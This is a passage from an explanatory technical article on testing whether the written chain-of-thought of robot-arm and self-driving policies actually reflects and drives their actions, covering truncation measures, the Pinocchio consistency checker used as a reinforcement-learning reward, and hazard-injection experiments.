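Most of the distance disappears once the policy has written "move left", so that phrase had the most influence on the direction. Every number in the table could be the same if the mug were on the right and the policy had justified the phrase by writing that the mug was on the left. The action would depend on the chain just as strongly, even though the chain was false and the arm was moving away from the mug.

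Conversely, a true chain can have a distance close to zero. If the image already makes the leftward movement obvious, the policy may choose it no matter how many fields of the chain come before the action.

The size of the distance can also mislead. If cutting the chain makes the gripper close instead of staying open, that change alone adds 1 to the sum, more than all the differences in the first row of the example. A policy may also move oddly after half a chain because it rarely or never had to act on one in training. Duan and colleagues set reasoning dropout to zero when they trained their policies, so that stage of training contained no deliberately shortened chains.

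Their results give some reason to worry about this. If every field adds something, removing the entire chain should change the action most, yet the distances with no text at all are notably low. They attribute this to OpenVLA's earlier training. A policy trained to act with no text and with a full chain, but not with part of one, could produce this pattern even if the text mattered little.

The measure is more useful for comparing policies. Fast ECoT scored about the same as ordinary ECoT for most steps but slightly lower when the cut removed the list of visible objects. Duan and colleagues attribute the lower scores of its asynchronous version to the delay between its text and its actions.

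### Functional and faithful reasoning in a driving model

Foutter and colleagues distinguish functional reasoning, which improves the policy's decisions, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the policy reached them. A chain of thought can have either property without the other. In their example, a car changes lanes and its stated reason is that a fallen tree blocks the road. If that reason is faithful, the car should stay in its lane once the tree is gone.

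Foutter and colleagues studied Alpamayo, a family of driving models that write their reasoning before they predict a path. They looked for a link between how well the reasoning matched the scene and how accurate the path was. NVIDIA trained these models first on labelled demonstrations and then with reinforcement learning. For 200 driving scenes, an annotator compared the reasoning written before and after reinforcement learning, judging whether it had changed and whether it matched the image. The researchers then measured whether the model from before or after reinforcement learning predicted a path closer to the human driver's.

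Reinforcement learning improved the sideways position of the path most reliably in scenes where it also improved the written explanation. But the path often improved even when neither the old nor the new explanation matched the scene, and even when the annotator preferred the explanation from before this training. When the two explanations were of similar quality, position along the road improved by similar amounts whether or not they matched the scene. The comparison splits 200 scenes into six groups averaging about 33 each, so Foutter and colleagues reasonably call the link inconclusive. It also doesn't test whether changing the explanation changes the path. A better path with a worse explanation suggests that the path did not need the explanation, but a partly wrong explanation might still have contributed to it.

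*Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* also argues, for robot arms, that better actions do not prove the reasoning was good, and that one written step covers so many action chunks that it can have little bearing on the next movement. "Pick up the soup" fits hundreds of different small movements, so a match with any one of them is weak evidence that the policy is following the plan. The paper's policy reasons in vectors instead, and training rewards vectors that a slowly updated copy of the same network can also use to predict the action. On the LIBERO-PRO benchmark, its success with moved objects averaged 39.3%, against 26.8% for π0.5. The vectors are useful by this test, but they contain no stated plan that a person could compare with the movement.

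### Pinocchio

Foutter and colleagues' strict definition of faithfulness requires interventions on the text, which they consider impractical to optimise directly. They therefore look for contradictions, since faithful reasoning should contain none. Their own driving planner writes a description of the scene, then a justification, then a named manoeuvre such as "yield" with "lane keeping". It then outputs 24 points that the car should pass through over the next six seconds. Foutter and colleagues check five links in this sequence:

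| Link | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|
| Image to scene description | The text mentions a pedestrian who is not there |
| Scene description to justification | The car yields to someone the description omits |
| Justification to manoeuvre | The text argues for stopping, but the named manoeuvre is to pass |
| Manoeuvre to path | The named manoeuvre is to stop, but the path continues at full speed |
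| Justification to path | The text promises to slow down, but the path speeds up |

An output counts as consistent only if it passes all five. Under their definition, consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because a policy could compute its path from the image alone and still write a text that fits that path. The second link is also less clear than it appears in the table. The model that labelled the data was instructed to compare the justification with the image and ignore the scene description, so a text that contradicts its own description could pass.

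The checker is Pinocchio, a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters. Foutter and colleagues trained it on 40,000 examples that Gemini 3.1 Pro had labelled consistent or inconsistent. Some of the examples had deliberately mismatched parts. On a sample of 100, Gemini's labels matched the majority of four human annotators 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the link. Pinocchio's balanced accuracy against held-out labels ranged from 78% on the second link to 94% on the third.

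They then used Pinocchio as a reward in reinforcement learning. With P_k for the probability it assigns to link k being consistent, the reward is

−(distance from the human driver's path) + Σ log P_k

plus a term for correct formatting. The logarithm makes one bad link expensive. Five links at 0.9 each contribute about −0.5, but if one of them drops to 0.01, the sum falls to about −5.

Before reinforcement learning, only 27.7% of the planner's outputs passed all five checks on about 20,000 held-out scenes from Germany. The table shows the results after training with different rewards.

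| Reward | Error in the path | Passed all five checks |
|---|---|---|
| Path only | 4.17 | 43.4% |
| Score from a general vision-language model | 4.28 | 57.5% |
| Text that makes the planner's own path more probable | 5.55 | 25.0% |
| Lower confidence in the path when the text implies another manoeuvre | 4.20 | 43.9% |
| Pinocchio | 4.32 | 61.4% |

Pinocchio raised consistency by 18 points over training on the path alone, and the error by about 4%. The rewards in the third and fourth rows favor paths that depend on the text, as Duan and colleagues' measure does. They did not improve consistency over training on the path alone, and in one case made it far worse. The tables do not show how much these rewards increased the dependence, but the result fits the mug example, in which an action can depend heavily on text that is wrong.

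Pinocchio's four-point lead over the general model calls for more caution because Gemini both labelled Pinocchio's training data and judged the final outputs. In effect, the planner was trained to produce outputs that Gemini would rate highly. Pinocchio did better than the general model on the two links that concern the path but worse on the two that concern the scene.

### Adding hazards to real scenes

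Foutter and colleagues also tested whether the text and the path respond to a change in the scene. They had Gemini edit one hazard into each of 66 German scenes, such as a fire, a fallen cyclist or a car driving on the wrong side of the road. Gemini then compared each model's output before and after the change. The table gives the share of scenes in which Gemini awarded full marks.

| Model | Text responds to hazard | Path responds to hazard | Text, path and hazard fit together |
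|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with Pinocchio | 18.2% | 31.8% | 7.6% |
| Trained on the path only | 16.7% | 24.2% | 4.5% |
| Trained with a general model's score | 9.1% | 21.2% | 4.5% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16.9% | 15.4% | 4.6% |

The paper's headline claim of a 1.6-fold improvement in response to rare scenarios comes from the last column, which compares 7.6% with 4.6%, or five scenes with three. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur nearly three-quarters of the time.

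The paths give somewhat better evidence. The Pinocchio planner changed course appropriately in 21 scenes and Alpamayo in ten, a gap of about 2.3 standard errors. The paper's text reports a seven-point advantage over a leading driving model, which is closer to the gap to the planner trained on the path alone than to the 16-point gap to Alpamayo. Even the best planner gave no fitting explanation for most of its appropriate reactions.

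In some failures, the action clearly contradicted the plan. With a cyclist added to the road, the planner trained on the path alone wrote that it should slow down, but the path it produced called for speeding up. Alpamayo wrote that it would yield, then steered without slowing.

The tests compare predictions on recorded scenes, and no car drove the predicted paths. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that the tests therefore do not show what happens when a small error changes what the camera sees next.

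### From driving to manipulation

The five checks would adapt easily to an ECoT chain. A detector could compare the object boxes with the image, a language model could compare the subtask with the movement phrase, and a program could compare the phrase with the action. In the mushroom example, the policy wrote that the cup was below the arm when it was in front. A check against the image should catch that error before the arm moves.

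Checking whether an action matches its plan is harder for a robot arm than for a car. A judge can tell from a plot of speed whether a car is about to stop, but a plot of a gripper's path does not show whether the fingers will hold a soup can or slip off it. That depends on contact, which GPT-4o had trouble judging even from images of the result. Checking a grasp against its plan therefore requires predicting the physical outcome, as in SEAL, and not just the path.

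The size of the benefit may not carry over either. Whether a light is red changes what a car should do, so stating it correctly in the text can matter a lot. On many LIBERO tasks, the scene already determines what the robot should do. When Karnik and colleagues corrected false statements in the reasoning of both kinds of model, Alpamayo's predicted paths improved, but DeepThinkVLA's success rate did not. None of the studies described here reports Pinocchio-style training of a manipulation policy, so its effect on a robot arm is unknown.

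### One faulty movement, judged four ways

Suppose a robot is told to put the soup in the basket. The soup is on the left of the table and the cream cheese is on the right. The arm moves right and picks up the cream cheese. The policy could have written either of two chains of thought before this movement.

| Test | "The soup is on the right, so move right" | "The soup is on the left, so move left" |
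|---|---|---|
| Compare the plan with the outcome | Mismatch | Mismatch |
| Cut the chain before the movement phrase | Large distance if the phrase set the direction | Small distance if the arm ignored the phrase |
| Check each link for contradictions | Text contradicts the image | Movement contradicts the text |
| Reverse the direction in the chain | Arm goes left if it was following the text | Arm still goes right |

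Comparing the plan with the outcome detects both failures but does not distinguish between them, and they need different fixes. In the left column, the policy misjudged where the soup was. Ten movements sampled from the same chain might all go to the right, so the chain needs correcting. In the right column, the chain was correct, and another sampled movement might well reach the soup. Checking each link distinguishes the two cases, but only if someone reads the results for each link, because both cases are scored as failures overall.

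Measuring "faithfulness" by cutting the chain of thought gives the higher score to the policy that followed its false text. An operator who used that score to decide which chains to believe would mistakenly trust the one that sent the arm to the cream cheese.

Most of these tests can miss a fault when the movement succeeds. The arm may go left out of habit, like the one that had learned to start with the mug on the left, while the policy correctly writes that the soup is on the left. The plan then matches the outcome, and no link contains a contradiction. Reversing the direction in the chain would show whether the arm follows the text, but even if it does, the policy may have written the original direction out of habit. Testing for that requires moving the soup to the other side of the table, just as Foutter and colleagues added a cyclist to the road.
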